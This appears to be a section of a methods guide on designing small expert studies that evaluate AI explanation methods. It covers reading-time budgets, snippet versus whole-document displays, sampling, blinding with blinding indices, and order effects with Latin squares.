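Experts should train on practice documents that do not appear in the main study. These should include good and bad explanations from every method, without labels, so that the experts learn to use the rating scale before the study starts. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilots in which physicians had to give their reasons when they disagreed strongly with the others. They also wrote a codebook with definitions and examples, which the physicians could consult throughout. Experts can discuss what the questions mean during practice, but should stop once the study starts,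 because their judgements of an item are no longer independent after they have discussed it.

A pilot also shows how long the work takes. Krishna and colleagues timed the task on themselves, but some freelancers still took half an hour to an hour longer than estimated. They paid $15 to $20 an hour for the time people took, and Bologna and colleagues paid $25 an hour. Hourly pay is safer than a fee per item, which rewards skimming. Practising specialists will usually charge far more than these rates.

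Studies of this kind have handled ethics approval differently. Institutional review boards, the committees that oversee research on people, judged the studies by Krishna and colleagues and by Hou and Wang exempt. The board for Bologna and colleagues decided that their study was not human-subjects research. Kim and colleagues state that theirs needed no approval because the annotators knew the notes came from anonymised patients. That reason addresses the patients' privacy but not the experts' interests. The researcher should ask the board before recruiting anyone, because a study that records how often professionals make mistakes collects data about them too.

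### How many documents an expert can read

A 10,000-token document has about 7,500 words. At 230 words a minute, an expert needs about 33 minutes to read it once and can read 11 such documents in six hours. At 300 words a minute, which according to *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* was long believed to be the average for silent reading, the expert can still read only 14.

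Many records are shorter. The table applies the slower speed to the record lengths that Stremmel and colleagues reported.

| Document | Tokens | Time for one reading | Documents in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median discharge summary | 1,430 | 5 min | 77 |
| Median chart | 4,043 | 13 min | 27 |
| Chart at the 75th percentile | 9,142 | 30 min | 12 |
| 10,000-token document | 10,000 | 33 min | 11 |

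These figures don't include time for judging, which can take longer than reading. The answers in Bologna and colleagues' study averaged about 100 words, which take less than half a minute to read, but the physicians spent almost four minutes on each, including reading the patient's question and rating the answer on three qualities.

Experts can judge short snippets much faster than long documents. Stremmel and colleagues estimated that a clinician could judge 200 ten-token fragments an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and so planned about six hours for 1,200. That was probably optimistic, since Kim and colleagues' two lay annotators worked full time for two weeks on 7,626 snippets of about 14 tokens each. Even if both annotators judged every snippet, each averaged only about 95 an hour, assuming a 40-hour week. At that rate, one person would still make about 570 judgements in six hours, compared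 with 11 readings of a long document.

The gap narrows if the expert makes several judgements about each document. Suppose reading takes $r$ minutes and each of $m$ judgements takes $j$ minutes. In $T$ minutes an expert can then finish

$$n = \frac{T}{r + mj}$$

documents. With $T=360$, $r=33$ and $j=1$, one judgement per document gives 10 documents and 10 judgements. Six judgements per document give 9 documents and 54 judgements. Those 54 carry less information than 54 judgements about separate documents would, but they cost only one document. Krishna and colleagues' timings show the same pattern. Their raters took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, but 41 seconds per clause overall, because they gradually got to know the source text.

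### Snippets, surrounding text and whole documents

Snippets shown on their own are the quickest to judge, but experts can't see the rest of the document. In an initial review for Stremmel and colleagues' study, one fragment considered informative for a pneumonia diagnosis was "pneumonia patient being discharged on maximal copd regimen including". A reader can't tell whether the words before it were "treated for" or "no sign of". Experts also can't tell from snippets what evidence a method missed. If one method finds a single obvious mention of a disease and another finds all six relevant passages, their snippets may get equally good ratings.

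Showing the snippet inside its paragraph reveals most nearby negations and makes abbreviations easier to interpret. At 230 words a minute, reading 150 words of context adds about 40 seconds. The expert still won't see relevant information elsewhere in the record, such as a note ruling out pneumonia three days after a doctor suspected it on admission. The added text can also make a method look better than it is, because an expert may find the real evidence in the next sentence and credit the snippet for it. Researchers should therefore ask about the marked words only and show the same amount of context for every method.

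A whole document with highlights is closest to real work, and only this display lets experts notice evidence the method missed anywhere in the document. It is also tiring to read, and experts can judge from the text and ignore the highlights. If they do, good and bad methods will seem equally useful.

Krishna and colleagues found signs of this when they tested whether highlights help people check a summary against a story of about 5,200 words. Raters judged 50 summaries with a planted error and 50 without. They saw the story with either no highlights, an algorithm's highlights, or highlights the researchers had chosen by hand, and accuracy was 93%, 92% and 92% respectively. For the first five clauses, the algorithm's highlights cut the time per clause from 116 seconds to 85, and the hand-picked ones cut it to 60. Over all clauses, the median times were 41, 48 and 40 seconds in the same order,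 so most of the time saving had disappeared.

The team also questioned five people who had used such highlights to check model-written summaries. Nearly all said they had to read the whole source, and nearly all also searched for keywords. Accuracy was already 93% without highlights, which left little room for improvement, but the experiment does show that even hand-picked highlights may not affect the final answer when readers have plenty of time. A whole-document study should therefore record decision time as well as accuracy, and give experts roughly the time they would have at work.

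A small panel can combine two of these displays by using a few whole documents to make real decisions and look for missed evidence, then judging a larger number of individual highlights in context. Experts can also read each record once without highlights and mark the evidence themselves. The researcher can then check every method against the same marks to find missed evidence, although this measures plausibility, not utility.

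### Judging long texts in small units

Experts can judge a highlighted document as a whole or one highlight at a time. Krishna and colleagues compared these approaches on 120 summaries, most of them written by models, of stories and biomedical articles. In one approach, raters gave each summary a single score for how well the source supported it. In the other, they answered yes or no to whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of clauses with a yes. Three people rated each summary in each way.

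Judging summaries clause by clause reduced disagreement between raters. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical articles. It fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3, when the team stopped the models from copying long phrases from the articles. Part of the improvement comes from averaging, since one odd judgement matters less among twenty. Different people gave the two kinds of rating, which may also have contributed. Both approaches ranked the summary-writing systems in the same order, but the clause judgements gave narrower confidence intervals for each system's score.

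The team then calculated how the results would change if raters judged only a random half of the clauses. The ranking of summaries stayed close to the one based on all the clauses (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match), but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30–40%. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, raters of the biomedical summaries disagreed more than they had when scoring whole summaries. Giving each rater a different random selection worked better than giving them all the same one. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial judging may miss problems in texts with very few errors.

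Bologna and colleagues later tested the approach with their six physicians and 300 answers to patients' questions, written by doctors or language models. Three physicians judged each answer, in some rounds as a whole and in others by rating up to six of its sentences. Agreement beyond chance on whether the answer was correct rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, and agreement on whether the answer mentioned risks was low with both methods. The team suggests that a physician can check a fact within one sentence, whereas relevance depends on several sentences and no single sentence shows that a warning is missing. The high agreement on correctness is less impressive because the physicians rated nearly every sentence correct and so had little to disagree about.

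For explanation methods, this suggests asking experts about each highlight separately to learn whether the passage supports the diagnosis. Whether the highlights are sufficient, or miss something important, depends on the whole document, so experts should answer that once, after reading all of it.

Judging highlights separately may also reduce a bias towards longer explanations. Doctors' answers, which were shorter than the models', scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when judged whole but 0.99 when judged sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians rating the answers gave the longer ones credit for their extra detail. A method that highlights half the page could benefit in the same way.

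Rating six sentences from an answer took 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. Scores from only three of the sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with scores from all six, and Bologna and colleagues recommend rating three to halve the work. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the three sentences are among the six. That overlap alone would give the two averages a correlation of about 0.7, even if sentences in the same answer were no more alike than sentences from different answers.

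### Sampling the documents

The sample should come from the kind of documents people will use the method on, excluding any used to train the model or tune the explanations. The simplest approach is to draw documents at random. If the researcher needs certain kinds of document, such as long records or rare diagnoses, they can instead divide the collection into groups (strata) and draw at random within each. The researcher should fix the sampling rule before looking at any explanations.

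Hou and Wang reviewed the explanations before the survey to make sure that none was obviously incorrect or irrelevant, then showed each participant one example of each method. Such a filter helps the worst method most, because it has the most bad explanations to remove. Even after this filtering, 21 of the 32 participants complained that the attention highlights were not relevant to the outcome.

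Selection can also remove model errors by accident, and users most need informative explanations when the model is wrong. Kim and colleagues used only codes that both of their models had predicted, so that the two methods would explain the same prediction. That aim is sensible, but the rule excluded every case where only one model predicted a code, and in each of those cases one of the models was wrong.

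A small random sample may also contain no model errors. If a model is wrong on 10% of documents, a random sample of 11 has a 31% chance of including no errors. It is safer to sample correct and incorrect cases separately and then reweight the results, as with the accuracy figures from the first fraud study. Suppose experts make the right decision on four of five documents where the model is right and one of five where it is wrong. The plain average is 50%, but weighting by the model's real error rate gives $0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%$. The researcher should also report the two groups separately, because a method can have a good average even if experts using it decide badly whenever the model is wrong.

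### Running every method on the same documents

Some records state the diagnosis in plain words, and others contain only a drug name and a laboratory value. If two methods explain different records, one may score higher just because its records were easier. Stremmel and colleagues ran their own method on 20 discharge summaries and the older method on another 20. Running both on the same 20 would have taken no more computing time and would have removed this possible cause of the difference they found.

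Using the same documents also makes the comparison more precise. Let $\sigma_D^2$ be the variance in ratings that comes from differences between documents, and $\sigma_E^2$ the remaining variance. If one expert rates $n$ documents per method, the variance of the difference between two methods' average ratings is

$$\frac{2(\sigma_D^2+\sigma_E^2)}{n} \text{ with different documents,} \qquad \frac{2\sigma_E^2}{n} \text{ with the same documents.}$$

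The document term disappears because a hard record lowers both methods' ratings. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the term's size. In that study, 47 people rated ten language models' answers to the same 62 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 14% of the variance in ratings and unexplained variation for 36%. At those figures, using the same items reduces the variance of a comparison by 28%, since $0.14/(0.14+0.36)=0.28$. Long medical records probably differ more than short questions do, in which case the gain would be larger.

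The methods should also explain the same prediction from the same model and highlight a similar amount of text. If one method fails on a document, perhaps because the document is too long, the researcher should drop that document from every method's ratings and report how often each method failed.

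## Hiding which method produced each explanation

Experts' expectations can distort the comparison even when every method explains the same predictions on the same documents. A clinician who has heard that attention weights are unreliable may look harder for faults in highlights labeled as attention weights. An employee may rate their own company's method more generously. Blinding means keeping raters, and where possible analysts, from knowing which method produced each explanation. It suits small panels because the researcher does nearly all the extra work.

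### The procedure

The team needs a key holder who knows which method produced each explanation, prepares the material, and has no contact with the experts.

1. The key holder removes all method names from the explanations, file names, document properties and interface. Web addresses and the small text boxes that appear when the cursor rests on a highlight are easy to overlook.
2. The key holder assigns neutral labels, such as A and B, afresh and at random for each item. If A always meant the same method, an expert who liked the first few explanations under that label might start to favour it.
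3. The key holder stores the key, which links labels to methods, where neither the experts nor the person who instructs them can open it.
4. The experts submit their answers, and the software locks them.
5. The analyst runs the whole analysis on data that contain codes instead of method names.
6. The key holder reveals the key.

The third step is to hide the key from the person who instructs the experts. Experts ask questions during a study, and someone who knows the key can give hints without meaning to. A team of two can have a script assign the labels and ask a colleague from another project to keep the key.

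*Deep Academic Survey* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used much of this procedure when three outside experts ranked literature surveys written by competing AI systems. The researchers removed method names from the documents and file names, changed the labels from topic to topic and stored the key separately. They also withheld the automatic quality scores until the experts had submitted their rankings. A study of explanations should likewise withhold functional scores until the experts have submitted their judgments, because an expert who knows that one method scored higher for faithfulness is no longer judging the explanations alone.

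Analysts need blinding because their choices, such as which ratings to exclude, can favour one method. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, fixed their statistical analysis in advance, and their statistician did not know which AI system was which. They excluded 18 ratings that physicians submitted in under ten seconds. An analyst who knew the names could have tried several cut-offs and kept the one that helped a preferred system.

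Coding the method names protects less against analyst bias when the results reveal which method is which. If one arm is a placebo and one code scores far below the others, the analyst can guess that this code is the placebo. Writing the analysis script before the data arrive, and testing it on invented ratings, protects better.

### Recognising a method without its name

Removing names is often not enough to hide which system produced a document. Surveys from Xu and colleagues' own system averaged 47 pages, those from a simple baseline 14, and those from an older system called AutoSurvey 112. On an automatic five-point score for figures and other visuals, Xu and colleagues' system got 5.0 and the other two got about 1.3. An expert who had ranked two or three topics could probably recognise each system by length alone, even if its label changed. Xu and colleagues instructed the experts not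 to infer which system was which, but that couldn't stop them from noticing such large differences in length.

The experts preferred the team's system to the baseline on 27 of 30 topics. If they could recognise a system's explanations from one topic to the next, an opinion formed on the first topic could have influenced their choices on the other 29. This could have happened even if they didn't know which system was the team's and so couldn't favour it out of loyalty. Good blinding should therefore also prevent experts from telling that two explanations came from the same method.

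The form of an explanation can reveal which method produced it. Attention weights tend to highlight scattered words, while a masking method that hides ten-token blocks produces highlights exactly ten tokens long. A language model's rationale usually consists of complete, confident sentences. Colours, the number of highlights and the way an explanation cites its evidence can also identify the method.

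Jesus and colleagues displayed explanations from their three methods in the same format to hide which method produced each one. They listed each explanation's six features in order of contribution, replaced the technical names with plain descriptions and converted the values into readable units, such as days instead of seconds. Features that raised the fraud score appeared in red and those that lowered it in green.

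The analysts could still have recognised LIME, because its explanations were nearly the same every time. TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared only half as often as LIME's. The analysts rated LIME significantly differently from the other two methods on whether it sped up their decisions, and they liked it least overall. Jesus and colleagues think the repetition is the likely reason.

Removing LIME's repetitiveness as a cue would have been a mistake, because it comes from what LIME computes and would bother analysts at work just as it did in the study. Fonts, colours and file names don't depend on the method, and a developer can change them in an afternoon. A reasonable rule is to standardise only the features that eventual users could have with any of the methods.

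This rule is hard to apply to some differences. A list of six features suits methods that score features, but it would lose information from a method that produces if-then rules. Suppose one if-then rule is to decline a purchase if the account is less than two days old and the delivery address is new. Listing account age and delivery address separately hides that both conditions must hold, which may be the most useful part. Extending every highlight to the nearest sentence boundary keeps fragments from revealing the method, but the added words may contain evidence the method missed. Using one shade for all highlights hides which passage mattered most.

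The researcher can measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness before and after such a conversion to check how much it changes an explanation. If expanding a method's highlights to full sentences doubles its comprehensiveness, the experts will be judging the conversion as much as the method.

When the format is part of what a method offers, a study can compare the methods in a common format to find which selects better content, or in their original formats to find which finished product works better. Experts may recognise the products in their original formats, so the main outcome of that comparison should be the experts' measured performance rather than their ratings. If the panel is too small for both comparisons, the study should use the common format when the hospital or bank will build its own interface, and the original formats when it will buy a product as it is.

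### Blinding 149 physicians to four AI systems

Feng and colleagues faced the same problem with answers to clinical questions. They compared OpenEvidence, an AI tool built for physicians, with three general-purpose models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the main part of the study, 149 practising physicians in 36 US states made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions from their own specialties. In each comparison, a physician saw two answers side by side and chose the better one, or neither, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

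The display software formatted both answers identically, but a physician who knows a tool might still recognise it from its citations, because the systems cite different sources in different styles. Removing the citations takes away part of what the tools offer, since physicians use them to check answers. Feng and colleagues randomly assigned about two thirds of the physicians to see text only and the rest to see text with citations, and each physician kept the same display throughout. They chose text only as the primary condition because citations could reveal the vendor.

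The main result was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a difference of 30.3 percentage points. The remaining 40.3% were ties. The table shows OpenEvidence's win difference against all three competitors combined.

| Condition | Accuracy | Source quality | Verifiability |
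|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (primary) | 24.7 | 38.8 | 26.2 |
| Text with citations | 35.7 | 59.3 | 59.7 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was longer | 35.9 | 55.6 | 43.5 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was shorter | 17.2 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| Physicians with an OpenEvidence account | 33.8 | 46.7 | 40.6 |
| Physicians without an account | 22.6 | 44.3 | 33.7 |
| Questions from a public benchmark | 14.1 | 27.6 | 25.3 |

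The rows on length and accounts combine data from both displays. OpenEvidence also led on clinical utility and completeness in every condition. In the primary analysis, GPT-5.5 had the lowest accuracy score, −21.1, while Claude (−1.5) and Gemini (−2.1) were close to zero.

With citations, OpenEvidence's lead on verifiability more than doubled. The citations may have made its answers easier to check, or they may have helped some physicians recognise OpenEvidence. Comparing the two displays can't separate these effects. The text-only display avoids the problem but makes one question odd, because physicians had to compare the quality of sources without seeing a source list. They could judge only by the guidelines and studies mentioned in the text, or by a general impression of authority.

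All four systems did better on accuracy when their answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 had the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, while the other three systems wrote answers of similar length. Length may account for much of GPT-5.5's last place, since its win difference on accuracy was 2.1 when its answer was longer and −23.2 when it was shorter. OpenEvidence still led when its answer was shorter, so length can't account for its whole lead. The results don't establish whether physicians rewarded length itself or the extra information that longer answers often contain.

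The comparison by prior use is the most direct evidence on whether physicians recognised OpenEvidence's answers. Of the 149 physicians, 78 had an OpenEvidence account. On accuracy, account holders favoured OpenEvidence by 33.8 points, and the 71 physicians without accounts favoured it by 22.6. Account holders may have recognised its style or found a familiar kind of answer easier to trust. Physicians who like such answers may also be more likely to sign up. Account holders' familiarity with OpenEvidence cannot explain the whole result, because physicians without accounts preferred it too.

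OpenEvidence also appeared in 742 of the 1,156 comparisons, or 64%, because the team deliberately sampled it more often. With equal sampling, each system would have appeared in half. The extra sampling made the comparisons with OpenEvidence more precise but gave physicians more chances to learn what its answers looked like.

OpenEvidence, the company with the most to gain, supplied the questions from its users' queries during one week in June 2026. It also emailed the physicians, collected the data and paid the participants. It had agreed on the data collection plan with the research team, none of whom is affiliated with the company. Of the 12,000 physicians it contacted, 1.2% completed the evaluation.

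Blinding can't correct for bias in which questions and participants a study includes. Physicians may bring OpenEvidence the kinds of questions it handles well, and those who answer its emails may differ from those who don't. Its accuracy lead fell from 24.7 points on the physicians' questions to 14.1 on 187 questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark. This drop suggests that the choice of questions matters about as much as how the answers are displayed. In a small study of explanations, someone with no stake in any of the methods should therefore choose the documents, run the sessions and keep the record of which method produced each explanation.

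### Locking blind answers before revealing the source

Experts cannot answer some questions blind. To judge whether a written explanation accurately reports a method's output, an expert has to see that output, and its form usually identifies the method. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* by starting with the questions that experts could answer blind.

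One study compared two ways of explaining models that predict, for example, whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The researchers' own method uses a sparse autoencoder to group measurements into clinical concepts, such as worsening kidney function between hours 18 and 30. They compared it with integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that scores each measurement at each hour separately. The raw outputs look very different, so the researchers had the same language model turn each one into plain text of under 150 words. They also matched the amount of information. The autoencoder's top five concepts covered 75 measurements on average, so they gave the language model the 75 highest-scoring measurements from integrated gradients.

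Four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared 50 pairs of these texts. They first judged which text better identified clinical concepts and which was more useful for deciding what to do next. They saw the outputs behind the texts, in a separate window, only after locking those answers, and then judged which text represented its output more faithfully. This last judgment doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because a text can accurately report an output that misdescribes the model.

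| Question | Autoencoder preferred | Integrated gradients preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies clinical concepts (blind) | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Useful for next steps (blind) | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Faithful to its source (not blind) | 4 | 4 | 42 |

The table counts the clinicians' majority verdict on each pair. The clinicians locked their first two answers before seeing the source, so it could not affect those answers. It could have affected the third, but with 42 ties there was little sign of a preference for either method.

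The blinding in the first stage was probably weaker than it looks. The first question was which text identified groups of related measurements instead of listing individual abnormalities, which nearly describes how the two methods differ. The autoencoder's concepts also had short names written by a language model, and the same four clinicians rated the plausibility of 30 such names in another part of the study. If they rated the names first, they may have recognised the wording.

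Yeo and colleagues tested how much the names contributed, using a language model as the judge. With the names, the autoencoder beat integrated gradients on clinical concepts 33 to 15, with two ties. Without them, the score was 24 to 23. Most of the autoencoder's advantage therefore came from the names rather than from how it grouped measurements. Including the names is fair because they are part of what the method offers, but a researcher who wants to know whether the grouping itself helps should remove them or give the other method names too.

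Using the same language model to write the explanations for both methods creates a different problem, because the model also received the patient's full table of measurements and can draw on extensive medical knowledge. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that it could write a fluent, sensible explanation from almost any source. This would make a poor method look better and shrink the difference between methods. One way to measure the effect is to give the same model a placebo, such as 75 randomly chosen measurements. If experts rate the placebo explanations as highly as the real ones, their ratings mostly reflect what the language model contributed.

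Asking the blind questions first also works for other information that experts need only for later questions. For example, they can rate a highlight, lock the rating, learn the correct diagnosis, and then judge whether the highlight would have misled them.

### Testing whether the blinding worked

The simplest test is to ask the experts to guess the source after they have locked their last answers and before anyone reveals the key. Asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues while they are still rating. Trials of medical treatments often do this, and a common way to summarise the guesses is Bang's blinding index. Heejung Bang, one of the statisticians who proposed it in 2004, compares it with two alternatives in Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*. For explanations from one method, the index is

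$$\text{BI} = \frac{n_{\text{correct}} - n_{\text{incorrect}}}{n_{\text{correct}} + n_{\text{incorrect}} + n_{\text{don't know}}}.$$

The blinding index is 1 if every guess is correct, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if equal numbers are correct and wrong. Suppose experts guess the source of 72 explanations from method A, and 40 guesses are correct, 20 are wrong and 12 are "don't know". The index is $(40-20)/72 = 0.28$. Researchers often consider blinding successful if the index is within 0.2 of zero, or sometimes within 0.3, so this result is borderline. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe these limits as ad hoc and recommend paying more attention to the estimate and its confidence interval. Here the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.48, which is too narrow if a few experts each made many of the guesses.

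A single index can be misleading, so the researcher should calculate one for each method. Suppose the same experts also judge 72 explanations from method B, and again answer "A" 40 times, "B" 20 times and "don't know" 12 times. The index for B is −0.28, and the two indices add up to zero. The experts tend to guess A but can't tell the methods apart. If they had instead answered "B" 40 times and "A" 20 times, both indices would be 0.28 and the sum would be 0.56, a sign that they could tell the methods apart.

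*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* discusses an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients (75%) who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, as did 36 of 45 (80%) who received a sham version. These shares are similar, so the patients' guesses had almost nothing to do with what they received, yet Bang's index for each group suggests that the blinding failed.

Participants who answer "don't know" may be sincere or just cautious. In one statin trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, undecided participants were asked to guess anyway. Of the 246 who did, 124 were right, about half, as expected if they really didn't know. This follow-up question takes a few seconds and is worth asking in a small study.

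Blinding can work well even when one source is an AI system. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also reanalysed a trial in which cardiologists received an initial interpretation from either AI or a sonographer, then guessed which had produced it. They were right 1,130 times, wrong 845 times and undecided 1,520 times. The index was 0.07 for the AI group and 0.09 for the sonographer group.

Estimates for individual experts are much less precise. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?* reports an index of 0.27 for one assessor's guesses about participants who received the active treatment, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.64. Another assessor answered "I do not know" every time. With two to four experts, the guesses can reveal a serious leak but can't rule one out.

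Experts can guess the method correctly even when length, layout and style contain no clue. If they have heard that method A is better, and its explanations really are better, they will attribute the good explanations to A and usually be right. Similarly, patients in drug trials who recover tend to guess that they received the drug. A high index may therefore mean that the blinding failed or that the methods differ in quality, and the index alone isn't enough to tell which.

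It helps to ask experts what they based their guesses on. "It always highlights ten words" suggests that the format gave the method away, while an expert who says "it found the right passage" was probably responding to quality. The researcher can also test the materials beforehand, without using the experts' time, by showing people outside the field a few labelled examples and asking them to sort new explanations by method. These people can see length, colour and style but can't judge whether a passage supports a diagnosis, so if they sort well, the format needs more work.

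Experts who have never heard of LIME or SHAP can't name the method behind an explanation. Researchers can instead show them explanations of two different documents and ask whether the same method produced both. If experts can recognize a method this way, their early opinion of it may influence their later ratings.

### How much blinding matters

The best evidence on blinding comes from medical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed such trials. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has improved, unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of blinded assessors, in the direction that favours the treatment. For example, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80 for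 a bad outcome, unblinded assessors would find about 0.51, making a modest benefit look large.

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations on subjective rating scales. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, that is about a quarter of a point, which could easily be as large as the difference between two explanation methods. But when researchers compared trials with and without blinded assessors, combining subjective and objective outcomes, they found no average difference (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.90 to 1.13).

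*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) later pooled 47 studies of this question, also with mixed results. The ratio for unblinded assessors was 0.86 in comparisons within the same trials and 0.82 in comparisons between trials. The one between-trial study that adjusted for other differences in trial design gave a ratio of 1.04, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.22.

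The within-trial comparisons are more relevant to explanation studies than the comparisons between trials. Trials that blind their assessors differ from other trials in many ways, and these differences can hide or mimic an effect of blinding. Many trials also measure objective outcomes such as death, which an assessor's expectations can hardly change. An expert rating how convincing a highlight looks makes a subjective judgement, and the closest parallel is two assessors judging the same patient when only one knows which treatment the patient received.

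The size of the effect may not carry over. Assessors in a medical trial may hope that a new treatment works, while an outside coder may not care whether LIME beats SHAP. Blinding probably matters most when experts have strong expectations, such as when they compare a company's own method with a rival's or human explanations with AI ones. This fits an experiment described earlier, in which placebo explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. A placebo arm needs blinding in any case, because experts who know that the highlights are random will ignore them.

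Blinding is still worth doing despite the uncertainty, because no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias once it is in the data, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*. If full blinding is impossible, the researcher can at least lock the ratings that experts can give blind, rely on measured performance for the rest, and report which cues could still have revealed the method.

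## Setting the order and sharing out the documents

Even when the method is hidden, an expert's judgement depends on when they make it. People get faster with practice, then tire, and they judge each explanation partly by comparison with the last one. If one method always comes first, these effects look like differences between methods.

Both fraud studies used a fixed order, so the effects of practice could be mistaken for effects of the explanations. The analysts worked first with the purchase data alone, then with the model's score added, and then with explanations. Jesus and colleagues chose this order so that the analysts could get used to each kind of information before seeing the next. The second study also tested the explanations in sequence, with SHAP first and the two placebos last. Analysts were slower with SHAP than with random features, and they escalated more purchases (3.2%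 versus 1.2%). In a footnote to *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues concede that the order may explain these differences. By the time the placebos appeared, the analysts had had time to learn to ignore unhelpful explanations.

Practice may also explain part of the 28 seconds per purchase that the score seemed to save, because every analyst had already worked through the data-only purchases. The team's regression adjusted for the analyst and the value of the purchase, but it could hardly have adjusted for order, because each arm ran in a single block.

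A fixed order with the score-only arm first has one advantage, because analysts who have already seen explanations may have learned which features matter to the model and can't unlearn this. The five cardiologists in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) likewise read their first 100 heart scans before they knew anything about the AI, and saw its results only for the remaining 100. However, with a fixed order, practice could account for some of any improvement. A researcher who needs a baseline unaffected by explanations can run the score-only arm first and repeat it at the end to estimate roughly how much the experts changed in between.

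### Four order problems

Experts who see two explanations at once may favour the one on the left, or whichever they read first. Randomising the sides averages this out in a large study, but less reliably in a small one. If a coin toss decides the sides for each of 24 pairs, one of the two methods will be on the left at least 16 times in about 15% of studies. It is safer to put each method on the left exactly 12 times and randomise which 12.

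Random order also averages out practice and fatigue if they affect all methods equally, but they don't always. In *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, radiologists judged CT images produced by different algorithms, and they disliked one type of image more as they went on. Randomising can't remove an effect like this, because the method's average rating depends on how long the experts work. The researcher can at least compare early and late ratings for each method.

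Early ratings may also understate the differences between methods. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which 240 workers scored the same five items in all 120 possible orders. The average scores of good and bad items were closer together at the start of the sequence than at the end. Workers may have avoided extreme scores until they knew what else was coming. Letting experts practise on good and bad explanations first should reduce this effect. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2026) gave participants a separate warm-up scenario with each display and excluded those scenarios from the analysis.

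The previous item can pull a rating in either direction. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. In two tasks with yes-or-no style answers, raters instead tended to avoid giving the same answer twice in a row. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts, they gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have.

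Adding raters doesn't remove the order bias if they all see the same order. Averaging 15 people's scores still left a gap of 0.12 in the translation data. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a separate random order, which turns the bias into noise that averages out. They studied crowdworkers and leave open whether experts show the same effect. Among the more reliable raters, the effect shrank by about two thirds between the first and last third of a 100-sentence set. An expert who reads only 24 long records may not rate enough of them for this to happen.

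Memory is the hardest problem to remove. An expert who sees the same record again may already know where the evidence is, and one who remembers the diagnosis will get it right whether the highlights are good or bad. Varying which method comes first gives every method the same benefit from memory, but it doesn't recover the differences between methods that memory hides.

Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, tested 33 radiologists a median of 35 hours after they had read ten chest X-rays. The radiologists recognised half of the repeated patients, even though they saw follow-up images rather than the originals. They also said they recognised 20% of the patients they had never seen. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, cite an experiment in which a gap of 50 days removed all conscious memory of images.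 A patient's history that took half an hour to read may stay in memory longer.

### Randomising within each expert

Every expert should judge every method, and chance should decide which documents each expert sees with which method. If three experts each judged only one method, a harsh expert would make a method look bad. Randomly assigning each person to one method works better with 200 participants, because the researcher can expect the groups to be similar. Both fraud teams handled this well. Amarasinghe and colleagues randomised purchases instead of analysts, and Jesus and colleagues gave each analyst 100 purchases with each explanation method.

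The order in which experts see the methods needs more control than simple randomisation provides. *ReVISit 2* (2025), a paper on software for running user studies, points out that random ordering does not guarantee enough coverage when there are few participants and many conditions. If three experts each start with one of three methods chosen at random, there is a 22% chance that each method goes first once and an 11% chance that the same method goes first for everyone.

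### Latin squares and Williams designs

A Latin square for $m$ methods is a set of $m$ sequences in which each method appears once in every sequence and once in every position. For methods A, B and C, one Latin square is ABC, BCA, CAB. If being shown first adds half a point to any method's rating, all three methods benefit equally.

This square does not balance which method comes immediately before each of the others. B follows A twice and never follows C. If A is so good that the next explanation looks poor by comparison, experts will judge B more harshly, but not C. This is an example of carry-over, where what an expert saw earlier affects a later judgement.

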